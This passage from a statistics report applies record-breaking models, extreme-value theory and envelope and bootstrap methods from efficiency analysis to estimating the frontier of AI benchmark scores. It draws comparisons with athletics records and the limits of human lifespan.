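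The fourth row of the table describes a random walk, in which each value starts from the previous one and moves a random distance up or down. This is closer to a technology in which every system builds on the last. The expected number of records in a symmetric walk of *n* steps is about 2√(*n*/π), whatever the distribution of the steps. *Skewness tunes the small-drift record rate of random walks and Lévy flights* (2026) attributes this independence to the Sparre Andersen theorem. For the length of the worked series, the formula gives 12.5, which is closer to 13 than either drift model's result, although such a walk has no tendency to rise. If the walk drifts upwards, the record rate again settles at a constant. For normal steps and a small drift, that constant is about 1.39 times the drift divided by the standard deviation of a step.

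Foster and Stuart's test uses record lows to distinguish the two explanations. A random walk without drift should produce as many record lows as record highs. In Epoch AI's table, every record low falls in the first week, the last on 18 September 2024, and none of the next 114 releases scored lower.

### More attempts

Records can also keep falling because more people try. In 1975 Mark Yang studied a population that grows by a constant factor from one contest to the next, with everyone's ability drawn from the same distribution. If there are *m*ₖ attempts in period *k*, the chance that period *k* sets a record is *m*ₖ / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ). When attempts grow by a factor λ each period, this chance approaches 1 − 1/λ. If attempts double every year, about half of all years continue to bring a record, though a typical attempt is no better than at the start.

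Growth in the number of releases looks the same as progress. The best of *m* Gumbel draws follows a Gumbel distribution shifted up by ln *m*, so growth by a factor λ has exactly the same effect on the best score of each period as a drift of ln λ. With the scatter assumed above, doubling the number of releases every year would add 2.7 points a year to the running maximum, about a fifth of the measured pace. Doubling it once would raise the running maximum by 2.7 points and leave the later slope unchanged. An analyst looking at a window around that one-off rise would see what appeared to be a burst of progress.

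The rate of releases in Epoch AI's table hardly grew. The first 61 took 316 days and the next 61 took 308. This is reassuring about the worked series, but Epoch AI chooses which systems to test, so the table could miss growth in the number developers release.

More frequent releases can also divide the same progress into more records. With uniform scatter, doubling the release rate gives about 41% more records a year even if the underlying pace stays constant. With Gumbel scatter and a small drift, the number of records barely changes. Shorter periods at the top are therefore ambiguous evidence of acceleration. A lack of releases does not explain the longest lead, which GPT-4 held for "roughly a year" according to Epoch AI. Another 54 systems were released in that time, although many were small and could not have competed.

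### Noise and rounding

If the true abilities are independent draws from one distribution and the noise is independent too, the noisy scores are also independent draws from one distribution, so the 1/*n* rule still holds exactly. Noise creates some false records and hides some real ones, but the expected number of records does not change.

With steady drift, noise widens the scatter and lowers the record rate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, typical for recent leaders on the ECI, to scatter of 5 points widens the total to 5.3 and reduces the Gumbel rate by about 6%. For random walks, *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error and noise* (Edery and colleagues, 2013) found that noise instead raises the number of records. It also found that limited precision, where a value counts as a record only if it beats the old one by a margin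 δ, lowers the number, and that larger margins lower it further. In both cases the count still grows as √*n*. For independent draws, a margin makes the count depend on the distribution, according to *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017), so the test of no progress loses its main advantage.

Requiring a new record to beat the old one by a set margin is a sensible precaution on the ECI, where GPT-5 Pro took the record from GPT-5 by 0.29 points. With a margin of at least 1 point, the worked series has 10 records instead of 13. With a margin of at least 2 points, roughly one standard deviation of a recent score, it has 8.

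Rounding has a similar effect because it creates ties, and a tie is not a record. With ECI scores rounded to whole points, GPT-5 Pro ties with GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 ties with GPT-5.5 Pro, which leaves 11 records. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (Wergen et al., 2012) shows when this matters. If the upper tail follows a power law, new records beat old ones by ever larger amounts and rounding eventually becomes negligible. If the tail is thin, the steps shrink until most of them are smaller than the rounding unit. The paper also analyses 50 years of daily temperatures from 361 American weather stations and finds that ties affected the record rate about as much as the warming trend did. Anyone who uses record counts to detect a weak trend has to correct for ties first.

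### Forecasting from records alone

Sometimes only the records survive, as in sports histories that list world records but omit the best performance in years without one. *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood* (Richard Smith, 1988) shows that those years are still informative. Let *fₜ* be the density and *Fₜ* the distribution function of the best performance in year *t*, both of which include a trend. A year with a new record *y* contributes *fₜ*(*y*) to the likelihood, and a year without one contributes *Fₜ*(*r*), the probability that the year's best stayed below the standing record *r*. The maximum likelihood estimates are the trend and spread that make the whole history most probable.

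In an invented example, the record stands at 100 and the best of each year varies with a standard deviation of 2. If the trend puts this year's expected best at 101, the chance of no record is 31%. If the expected best is 103, the chance is 7%. A year without a record therefore favours the slower trend by more than four to one. A line fitted only to the records ignores that year, which is one reason such lines tend to be too steep.

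None of the 20 AI releases after Claude Fable 5, in the summer of 2026, set a record. If releases are independent and each has a 5% chance of setting a record, as with Gumbel scatter, the chance that none of the 20 sets one is about 36%. At the 14% rate of uniform scatter, it is only 5%. This favours Gumbel scatter by about seven to one, although the eight records of the previous ten months had favoured uniform scatter.

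Smith tried the method on mile and marathon records. The mile records fitted a linear improvement from 1931 onwards. The marathon records improved steadily until 1965 and then much more slowly. He found the short-term forecasts satisfactory but doubted that anyone could trust such trends over the long term.

A straight line through the mile records of 4:09.2 in 1931 and 3:46.32 in 1985 reaches about 3:29 by 2026. That is too fast: *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?* (Mabe and Smith, 2026) gives Josh Kerr's new mark as 3:42.66. A marathon forecast erred in the other direction. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record* (2014) applied Smith's model to the best men's time of each year since 1988, a period with 10 world records in 27 years. It forecast that a typical year's best would drop below two hours between 2030 and 2037, with the world record perhaps doing so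 a few years earlier. By August 2026, Sebastian Sawe had run the London Marathon in 1:59:30.

A likely reason is that the trend changed slope, because Nike introduced a new kind of racing shoe in 2017. Mabe and Smith studied the women's race in Chicago, where the 2024 winner finished in under 130 minutes. Using results from earlier years, they estimated the chance of such a time at 1.1% with a straight trend and 25% with a trend that could change slope in 2016.

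Later methods relaxed some of Smith's assumptions. In *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems*, Carlin and Gelfand (1993) used simulation to handle dependent observations and averages that shift over time, with Olympic high jumping as their example. In *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records*, Terpstra split the forecast into the chance that a record falls and the amount by which it falls.

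### How big the steps are

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, focused on how much records improve. They began with speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has many records (1,731 in 25 categories). They then studied 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, collected from the website Papers with Code up to November 2021. Each benchmark had at most 13 improvements, too few to fit a separate curve reliably.

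Their solution was a random-effects model. Write *Rₜ* for the *t*th record error rate on a benchmark and convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the error rate divided by the success rate. The size of the next improvement in log-odds, *Dₜ*, then follows

log *Dₜ* = α + β log *t* + ε.

Each benchmark has its own α, but all the α's come from one normal distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with three records also uses data from the others. The fitted β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

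Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it with their model. A baseline that always predicts no improvement had a mean absolute error of 16.9%, which the power-law model reduced to 10.6%. This baseline is easy to beat because every hidden case was an improvement. A version in which the steps shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 10.8%, so the results are much stronger evidence that steps diminish than that they follow a power law. For speedruns, they also forecast the record eight weeks ahead, when it might not have changed, and reduced their squared-error measure from 3.99% to 3.17%.

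They also rejected the no-progress case on timing. If attempts were draws from a fixed distribution at a constant rate, the gaps between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In both datasets the gaps stayed constant or grew slowly. They were equally sceptical that a growing number of attempts explained this, because a model that can choose any growth rate and tail shape can fit any series of records.

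The spread of ε matters most for detecting errors. Its standard deviation is about 1 on a natural-log scale, so the top of a 95% interval for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that an improvement ten times larger than the recent norm happens at most about one time in fifty. This follows from the fit, because a factor of ten is 2.3 on the log scale, or 2.1 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about 1.6% of the time. Roughly 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4 or more, which agrees with the normal assumption.

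Their data end before ChatGPT, but the worked series allows a small test on later data because the ECI also uses log-odds. Its 12 steps range from 0.29 to 6.03 points, with a median of 2.2. Fitting the same equation to them gives a β of −0.37 with a standard error of 0.34, which is compatible with both the old value and no shrinkage. The decline comes entirely from the first step, o1's 6-point jump, without which β is almost exactly zero. No step was ten times the median, but an event that happens once in fifty steps would probably not appear in only 12.

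The false Qwen3-Max score led by 7.8 points, only 3.6 times the median step. Under Erdil and Sevilla's spread, roughly one genuine improvement in nine is at least that large, so the size of the lead alone is weak evidence that the score was false.

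## Extreme-value theory: estimating the limit behind the records

Extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, uses the scores just below the record as well as the records themselves. An analyst can use it to estimate how likely a score of a given size is and, in some cases, the highest possible score.

### Two limit theorems

As in the calculation of the winner's luck, the highest of *n* independent scores from one distribution *F* is below *z* with probability *F*(*z*)ⁿ. This is little help to someone who has only a rough estimate of *F*, because a small error in *F* becomes a large one in the *n*th power. Between 1928 and 1943, Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko showed that most details of *F* stop mattering as *n* grows. If the highest score, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one family,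 the generalised extreme-value distribution:

*G*(*z*) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }.

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape, and the formula applies wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. To use it, an analyst divides the data into blocks, such as years, takes the highest value from each, and fits the three parameters to those values.

Keeping one value per block wastes data, since a good year's third-best score may beat a bad year's best. A second theorem covers every value above a high threshold *u*. If *y* is the amount by which a value exceeds *u*, then for large *u* the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

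*H*(*y*) = 1 − (1 + ξ*y*/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape parameter ξ is the same in both formulas, and σᵤ = σ + ξ(*u* − μ). *Extreme Value Theory* (Smith, 2009) explains both results and the meaning of ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and has no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the block maxima follow the Gumbel distribution and the excesses an exponential one, so very high values are possible but quickly become rare. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ. The uniform scatter that gave the AI series so many expected records has ξ = −1.

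### How ξ moves the ceiling

In an invented example, the best AI score of each half-year has μ = 160 and σ = 2.

| ξ | Median best score | Score that the best exceeds 1% of the time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 160.7 | 165.0 | 166.7 |
| −0.2 | 160.7 | 166.0 | 170 |
| −0.1 | 160.7 | 167.4 | 180 |
| −0.05 | 160.7 | 168.2 | 200 |
| 0 | 160.7 | 169.2 | none |

Changing ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling by 10 points, which is more than eight months of progress at the pace of the worked series. The same change raises the 1% level by 1.4 points and does not change the median.

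Only the highest few values carry much information about ξ. When an analyst fits the generalised Pareto distribution to *k* excesses by maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*, provided ξ is above −½. With 30 excesses and a true ξ of −0.2, the standard error is 0.15, and a typical 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 0.09. The ceiling is 4 points above μ at the lower end of that interval, and there is no ceiling at the upper end. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 256 excesses. Lowering the threshold gives more excesses, but the theorem holds only far out in the tail, so a threshold that is too low biases the estimate.

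### A ceiling that rises with time

Both theorems assume a distribution that doesn't change over time. The usual way to allow for progress is to let the location rise with time, μₜ = μ₀ + μ₁*t*, and keep σ and ξ fixed. The whole distribution then shifts upward at the same rate, and its ceiling stays σ/|ξ| above the location.

Medford (2017), in *Best-practice life expectancy*, did this for the highest national life expectancy in each year, a series whose single straight trend line Vallin and Meslé had replaced with segments. Each block is one year of data from 241 countries. Medford started each fit after the latest bend in the trend, which left between 29 and 63 annual maxima to estimate four parameters. For women's life expectancy at birth, ξ was estimated at −0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero, so Medford set it to zero. To check whether dependence between neighbouring years mattered,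 Medford refitted the model to every second and every third year.

| Series | Annual maxima | Rise per year | ξ, all years | ξ, every 2nd year | ξ, every 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women at birth | 58 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Men at birth | 63 | 0.16 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.99 |
| Women at 65 | 46 | 0.16 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Men at 65 | 29 | 0.12 | −0.29 | 0.13 | −1.05 |

The yearly rise never changed by more than 0.01, but ξ changed a great deal. For men at 65, the estimated ceiling is 0.7 years above the location with all the data and 0.2 years above it with a third of the data, while with half the data there is no ceiling. Medford blames the shortage of data, which is reasonable because using every third year leaves ten points to fit four parameters. Frontier analysts, however, often have fewer than the 29 points in the full series.

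The extreme-value part of the model also contributes little to the forecast. Medford's median forecast for female life expectancy at birth in 2050 is 95.1 years, with a 2% chance that it exceeds 96.4. An earlier projection with a slightly steeper trend gave 96.6, and the United Nations projection, with a much flatter one, gave 91.35. The gap between these two projections, which assume different slopes, is about four times the gap between Medford's two figures.

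For a few years in which an eastern European population had the highest life expectancy, Medford thought the figure was probably overstated and manually substituted the second-highest value. The fitting procedure would not have caught such errors.

### The fastest possible 100 metres

Athletics suits the theory much better, because thousands of people run the same distance and officials time them to a hundredth of a second. *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) estimates the best possible result in 28 events "given today's state of the art". It uses one personal best per athlete and fits the tail of the distribution. For the men's 100 metres, with 970 runners, the limit was 9.29 seconds, according to a news release carried by SooToday. For the men's marathon, Einmahl and Magnus thought the record could fall by at most 49 seconds. Runners have since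 beaten that limit by more than four minutes. Shoes and training have changed, so this does not refute the estimate, but it does show how quickly a limit based on current conditions can go out of date.

Einmahl and Smeets (2011) repeated the estimation for the 100 metres in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, using personal bests up to June 2008, and got limits of 9.51 seconds for men and 10.33 for women. The lower 95% confidence bounds were 9.21 and 9.88, according to *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint?* (2009). When they added four more years of results in 2012, their estimate for men fell to 9.36 (*UvT-econometricians*, Univers, 2012).

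Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used far more data, with up to five annual bests per athlete, for a total of 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 by 2,528 women. When ξ is negative, a plot of the top speeds against their rank raised to the power −ξ is nearly a straight line, and extending the line to rank zero gives the maximum speed. They estimated ξ at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women from the top 5% of times. To avoid relying on one threshold, they recomputed everything with the top 3% to 7% and took the median. The estimated limit is 9.56 seconds for men, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49, and 10.34 for women, with a bound of 10.20. Usain Bolt's 9.58 is the upper bound for men, because the limit cannot be slower than a time someone has run.

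Some of the gain in precision came from allowing each athlete a different distribution. Einmahl and He found that the correct variance was about 35% lower than the variance obtained by treating all the times as draws from one distribution. Even so, successive estimates of the men's limit have been 9.29, 9.51, 9.36 and 9.56 seconds, a range of 0.27 seconds, and this is about as favourable a case as the theory is likely to get.

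### Judging a suspect record

On 12 September 1993, the Chinese runner Wang Junxia took more than ten seconds off the women's 3,000 metres record, which had stood since 1984 (Los Angeles Times, *Runners' Historic Week Has Downside*). The next day she took off another six, finishing in 8:06.11 (486.11 seconds), compared with 502.62 seconds for the 1984 record. She passed the drug tests, but many people suspected doping. In *Statistics for Exceptional Athletics Records*, Robinson and Tawn (1995) tried to work out whether a clean athlete of the time could have run so fast.

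They took the five best times of each year from 1972 to 1992 and let the location improve along a curve that levels off. Using several values per year instead of one gives more information about ξ. Their 90% interval for the fastest possible time ran from 0 to 501.1 seconds, which includes Wang's time but gives no useful lower bound. The data were also consistent with values of ξ near zero or above, for which there is no limit.

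Smith replied in 1997 with a simpler model that had no trend and used only data from 1980 onward. The 90% interval shrank to 488.2–502.29 seconds and excluded Wang's run. When he added her run to the data, the 95% interval became 481.9–502.43 and included it. Leaving a suspect value in the data before testing it makes it look more plausible. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.039, which Smith described in his notes as "still not conclusive".

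He then calculated how likely a time of 486.11 or better was, given the earlier results and given that someone would break the record in 1993. Averaging over all plausible values of μ, σ and ξ, weighted by their posterior probability, he got 0.00047, which he later revised to 0.0006. This is far stronger evidence than the interval for the limit, because a distribution with a negative ξ thins out well before its ceiling, so a possible time can still be very improbable. In the invented example with ξ = −0.2, the ceiling is 170, but a half-year's best score has only a 0.03% chance of exceeding 168. In *SAIL talk*, Smith treats a very small probability of this kind as circumstantial evidence of drug use. According to *A Look at the Women's World Records* (2016), Chinese media published a letter in 2016, written in 1995, in which Wang and nine teammates reportedly admitted to doping.

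The same calculation led to a different conclusion about the Chicago winner from the previous section, Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya, whose 2:09:56 in October 2024 beat the women's world record by almost two minutes. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) fitted the ten best women's times from each Chicago race up to 2023. The estimated limit for 2024 was 2:12:33 with a straight trend, slower than the time she ran, and 2:07:15 with a trend that could bend in 2016. The probability that the limit lay below 2:10 was 3.4% in the first model and 98% in the second. Even under the straight trend, if a new world record were set, it had a 35% chance of being under 2:10, compared with 0.06% for Wang's time. Across many versions of the model, the chance of a winning time that fast ranged from 0.4% to 39%, and Mabe and Smith found no reason in the performance alone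 to suspect doping.

A year later, the Athletics Integrity Unit announced a three-year ban for Chepngetich, who had tested positive for a banned diuretic in March 2025 (*Howman*, 2025). Her record stands because she set it before that sample was taken (BBC, *Marathon record holder Chepngetich given three-year ban*). Mabe and Smith repeated in August 2026 that they saw no reason to dispute it. The positive test does not show that she cheated in Chicago. This method cannot settle the question either, because it cannot detect fraud that produces a plausible time.

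### The limit of human life

In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that the maximum human lifespan "is fixed and subject to natural constraints", partly because the highest ages at death reported each year had stopped rising. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, called this an inappropriate use of statistics. They took 566 validated cases of people who died after age 110 and fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the years each had lived beyond 110. The fit was consistent with ξ = 0, meaning a constant risk of death after that age. Under this model, the estimated chance of surviving another year was 47% at every age above 110, with a 95% interval from 44% to 50%.

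The way the database collected its cases had a large effect on the estimated limit. It typically lists people who died between two dates, so someone born late enough can appear only if they died fairly young. Statisticians call this truncation. When Rootzén and Zholud ignored it, they found a hard limit of 116.0 years in the Japanese data and none in the French data. The Japanese limit disappeared once they accounted for truncation.

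Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reviewed the dispute and reanalysed newer data. They also found that the risk of death is constant after about age 109. Their point estimates usually implied no limit to lifespan, and the lower ends of their 95% intervals for the limit were around 130 years. They attribute some earlier findings of a limit to the choice of threshold. The risk of death rises until at least 105, so a generalised Pareto distribution fitted mostly to people aged about 100 has to give a finite limit, whatever happens at later ages.

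Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.45, lived 3.18 years longer than anyone else in the database. If the risk of death is constant, the chance that the longest of 566 lives reaches her age is 5%, which is unusual but plausible. Rootzén and Zholud removed her and their conclusions did not change, because the other 565 lives are enough to determine ξ. Her age matters more to people who believe in a ceiling, which must be at least 122.45 with her in the data but could be as low as 119.3 without her. A false record therefore sets a minimum for every later estimate of the ceiling, no matter how many correct observations are in the data.

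Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied that it makes little difference whether the chance of living far beyond 120 is zero or merely extremely small. The two sides' estimates are close. With a 47% chance of surviving each year, a person aged 110 has about one chance in three million of reaching 130, and Rootzén and Zholud expected the record for the following 25 years to fall between 119 and 128. The two sides still disagree about ξ, and no realistic amount of data on 120-year-olds will settle whether it is exactly zero or slightly negative.

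### AI scores

Einmahl and He had about 1,260 men's times in the top 5%, while the top 5% of Epoch AI's 220 systems is only 11 systems. If ξ for the AI systems were −0.2, the standard error of its estimate would be 0.24, and a typical 95% interval would run from −0.67 to 0.27. Block maxima are no better, because the worked series lasts only seven quarters and a model with a trend has four parameters.

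This uncertainty makes the theory of little use for judging a suspect AI score. The false score for Qwen3-Max, for example, led by 7.8 points. If the margins of new records have a scale of 3.9 points, as the Gumbel scatter in the previous section implies, then 14% of new records would lead by at least 7.8 points at ξ = 0, 8% at −0.2, 2% at −0.4, and practically none at −0.5. All four values of ξ are inside the interval, so an analyst could call the score unremarkable or impossible without contradicting the data.

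The 11 systems are not independent either, because rivals copy one another's methods and release systems in families. Sport has a milder version of this problem. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), a study of men's tennis, points out that analysts usually treat an athlete's repeated results as independent or keep only the best one.

A stopwatch measures a sprint almost exactly, but researchers have to infer a tennis player's strength from match results, just as they infer an AI system's ability from tests. If the measurement errors are normal, the recorded scores have no upper limit even if the abilities do. An extreme-value fit to the scores therefore estimates the wrong tail unless the analyst also models the error. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) does something similar for weightlifting by treating each lifter's capability as a hidden quantity.

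Developers also choose what to release, often knowing their rivals' scores, and may hold back a system that would not lead. This cuts off part of the distribution, as the collection dates did for the Japanese supercentenarians. Rootzén and Zholud could correct for those dates because the database documents them, but nobody outside the companies knows the rules for releasing AI systems. The systems are also not random attempts at a fixed task. If no developer has yet spent ten times as much on training, existing scores contain little information about what such a system would achieve, even though the ceiling for a given date includes that system if someone could have paid for it.

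The estimated limit for AI depends on the assumed trend in progress, as in the marathon, where two reasonable trends put the limit five minutes apart. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, and according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the differences between leading systems vanish as their scores approach it. A generalised Pareto fit to percentages would then find a ceiling near 100%, which is a property of the test. The result also depends on whether scores are expressed as percentages or as log-odds, the scale behind the ECI. If the error rates of the best systems are spread evenly just above zero, ξ is −1 for the percentages, which implies a ceiling, and 0 for the log-odds, which implies none.

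Two recent papers on extreme-value theory in machine learning concern the tail of what one system does or predicts, whereas estimating a frontier requires the tail across systems. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) fitted extreme-value distributions to the worst outcomes of individual machine-learning systems, in 80 experiments that looked for extreme discrimination between groups. Testers can generate as many cases as they need for such a system, so they avoid the shortage of data that limits frontier estimation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews ways to improve a system's predictions beyond its training data, for example in weather forecasting, where AI models do worse than physical ones on record-breaking events.

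## Envelope methods from efficiency analysis, and their outlier-resistant forms

Economists who compare firms have much the same problem as people who track AI. They want to know the most that anyone could produce from given inputs, but they see only what a limited number of firms actually produced. Extreme-value theory relies on assumptions about the tail of a distribution. Envelope methods instead use assumptions about which combinations of inputs and outputs are possible, and draw the tightest boundary around the data that those assumptions allow.

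### From bakeries to release dates

Michael Farrell published the first formal study of this kind in 1957. He measured a firm's efficiency by its distance from the boundary, meaning how much more it could produce with the same inputs, or how far it could cut its inputs and still produce as much.

Suppose bakery A makes 100 loaves with 2 workers, bakery B makes 160 with 4, and bakery C makes 110 with 3. The mildest useful assumption is free disposal, which means that if 2 workers can make 100 loaves, then 3 workers can make 100 or fewer. With no further assumptions, the boundary is a staircase, and the region under it is the free disposal hull, which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens introduced in 1984. Bakery C lies on the staircase because no bakery with 3 workers or fewer makes more.

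Farrell added a second assumption, convexity, under which any mixture of two possible combinations is also possible. Half of A plus half of B makes 130 loaves with 3 workers, so bakery C could make 18% more than it does. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes later turned this calculation into a linear programme, and Rhodes named the approach data envelopment analysis, or DEA. For a firm with input *x*₀ and output *y*₀, the programme finds the largest λ for which there are weights ξ₁, …, ξₙ satisfying

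λ*y*₀ ≤ Σ ξᵢ*y*ᵢ,  *x*₀ ≥ Σ ξᵢ*x*ᵢ,  Σ ξᵢ = 1,  ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights describe the mixture of real firms that would outperform this one by the most. For bakery C, the weights are ½ on A and ½ on B, and λ is 1.18.

In the AI setting, calendar time takes the place of workers and a benchmark score takes the place of loaves. Free disposal then means that whatever developers could build on one date, they could also build on any later date. The free disposal hull of a list of release dates and scores is the region under the running maximum, so plotting record scores against time is already an efficiency analysis with one input. However, the economists' "frontier" corresponds to the ceiling in AI, not to the ability of the best system that developers actually built.

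Convexity is a much stronger assumption when the input is time, because it implies that progress never speeds up. In the worked series, the convex envelope touches only four of the 13 records: o1-mini, o1, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. For 7 October 2025, the linear programme gives 154.0, although the record that day was 150.29. It puts 40% of the weight on o1 and 60% on GPT-5.5 Pro, which did not yet exist. When progress does speed up, the envelope's estimates for earlier dates rise. Adding the 174 points that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026 raises the estimate for 23 April 2026 from 161.7 to 164.9.

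Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, review the theory of both estimators and insist that researchers should test convexity before relying on it. If the convexity assumption is false, DEA does not converge to the true frontier, however much data there is. AI progress accelerated, so the staircase is the safer choice.

### No score above the frontier

Both methods assume that no data point lies above the true frontier. Economists call such frontiers "deterministic". The assumption is reasonable for loaves, which a clerk can count, but false for AI scores, which contain noise. If it held, the running maximum could err only by underestimating the ceiling, because even the best system might fall short of what was possible. Noise tends to push the running maximum up, and the two errors may not cancel.

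Under this assumption, the error of the free disposal hull shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(*p*+*q*)) and that of DEA in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*p*+*q*+1)), where *p* is the number of inputs, *q* the number of outputs and *n* the number of observations. For the running maximum, which has one input and one output, the free disposal hull rate is *n*^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many systems.

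Each further input slows the estimator's convergence. An analyst might reasonably want to add training compute (the number of calculations that developers use to train a system) or price, because a system that cost ten times as much should score higher. Simar and Wilson describe a way to express the resulting loss of precision, as the number of observations that would give an equally large error in a correctly specified parametric model. For the free disposal hull and 220 systems, that number is 220 with time as the only input, about 36 with two inputs and about 15 with three.

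### Why resampling the systems fails

To get an interval for the frontier, the ordinary bootstrap would draw *n* systems at random, with replacement, from the list of *n*, take the highest score, and repeat this thousands of times. A resample misses the top system with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is close to 1/*e*, or 0.368, so about 63.2% of resamples have exactly the original maximum.

*Confidence Intervals for DEA-type Efficiency Scores* (Bădin and Simar, 2003) gives the general result that, for large *n*, the highest score in a resample is one of the original top *j* with probability 1 − *e*^(−*j*). This is 63.2% for the top score alone, 86% for the top two and 95% for the top three. A one-sided 95% interval taken directly from the resamples therefore runs from the third-best score to the best. If no score lies above the ceiling, the ceiling is above this whole interval. More data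 do not help, because the 63.2% does not fall as *n* grows.

METR's bootstrap avoids this problem because it estimates one system's horizon by resampling tasks and attempts. The problem arises when someone resamples the systems themselves to get an interval for the highest horizon among them.

One repair is to flip the interval upwards, so that it runs from the best score to that score plus the gap between the best and fourth-best. If the density of systems is positive right up to the ceiling, this interval has 87.5% coverage, not the 95% that bootstrap reasoning gives. Bădin and Simar explain that the correct coverage can be calculated without resampling.

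An even simpler interval from extreme-value theory uses only the top two scores. With 95% confidence, the ceiling lies between the best score and the best score plus 19 times the gap between the top two. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, which gives an interval from 162.5 to 177.1. The multiplier of 19 again assumes a positive density at the ceiling, which is the case ξ = −1 in the notation of extreme-value theory. Efficiency economists usually take this value for granted instead of estimating ξ. If ξ were −0.2, roughly what Einmahl and He found for sprinters, the multiplier would be 97 and the interval would reach 237.

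### Two bootstraps that work better

The ordinary bootstrap fails because the list of scores has a hard upper edge and every resample inherits it. Simar and Wilson's solution was to draw from a smoothed version of the data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the frontier and divide each firm's output by the frontier output for its inputs. Firms on the estimated frontier get a ratio of 1.
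2. Smooth the distribution of these ratios. Since smoothing would spill past 1, add a mirror image of each ratio first (0.9 gets a twin at 1.1), smooth the doubled set, and fold the upper half back down.
3. Give each firm a new ratio drawn at random from the smoothed distribution. Its inputs stay the same, but its output changes.
4. Estimate the frontier again from the new outputs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 about 2,000 times.

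The gap between the repeated estimates and the original one approximates the gap between the original estimate and the truth, so the analyst can use it to decide how far to shift and widen the interval.

Simar and Wilson (1999) tested this in *Performance of the Bootstrap for DEA Estimators and Iterating the Principle*, using simulated industries with one input, one output and a known frontier. In each of 1,000 datasets, they checked whether a nominal 95% interval contained the true efficiency of one particular firm. They compared the smoothed version with two ordinary ones, one resampling the firms and the other the ratios. The table shows the results for a curved frontier.

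| Number of firms | Smoothed bootstrap | Resampling firms | Resampling ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84.3% | 88.9% | 68.9% |
| 100 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| 800 | 81.0% | 70.8% | 47.8% |
| 6,400 | 86.8% | 73.7% | 58.8% |

Only the smoothed bootstrap is guaranteed in theory to reach 95% coverage as the number of firms grows, but it was still 8 points short with 6,400 firms. Simply resampling the firms did better at 25 firms, which is nearer to the size of most AI datasets, but that advantage was gone by 100 firms. The smoothed bootstrap did much better when the true frontier was a straight line through the origin, covering 93% with 25 firms and 95% with 800. Simar and Wilson therefore suggest a second layer of bootstrapping, which measures the interval's actual coverage in simulated data and adjusts the nominal level until that coverage is 95%.

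The other remedy is subsampling, where each resample contains *m* systems, with *m* much smaller than *n*. Kneip, Simar and Wilson showed that this works if *m* grows more slowly than *n*, for example as *n*^0.8. That rule gives an *m* of 75 for 220 systems, so the top system would appear in 29% of resamples instead of 63%. The analyst then uses the known convergence rate to shrink the spread of the results, to allow for the smaller sample.

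In simulations with one input and one output, an exponent near 0.8 gave good coverage for every sample size from 25 to 800. With two inputs and two outputs, the best exponents were 0.65 to 0.70, and a bad choice could make coverage very poor. According to Simar and Wilson, a later rule for choosing *m* from the data works well even in moderate samples.

Neither remedy helps with a gross error. If Epoch AI's table had listed Qwen3-Max at the false score of 157.77, both methods would have assumed that score was achievable and built an interval upwards from it.

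### The best of *m* random systems

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2002) proposed a less extreme benchmark, the order-*m* frontier. Its value at date *t* is the highest score among *m* systems drawn at random from those released by *t*, averaged over all possible draws. As *m* grows, it approaches the ordinary frontier.

The calculation needs no simulation. If the scores from lowest to highest are *y*₍₁₎, …, *y*₍ₙ₎, the highest of *m* draws is *y*₍ᵢ₎ with probability (*i*/*n*)ᵐ − ((*i* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ, and the order-*m* frontier is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities. For example, with ten systems (the nine record-setters up to the end of 2025, plus Qwen3-Max) and *m* = 5, the top score has a weight of 41%, the second 26% and the third 16%.

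Aragon, Daouia and Thomas-Agnan (2005) defined the frontier by a quantile instead of an average. For their order-α frontier, the analyst chooses a share α, such as 90%, and takes the highest score that more than 1 − α of the systems reach. With ten systems and α = 90%, at least two must reach it, so the frontier is the second-best score.

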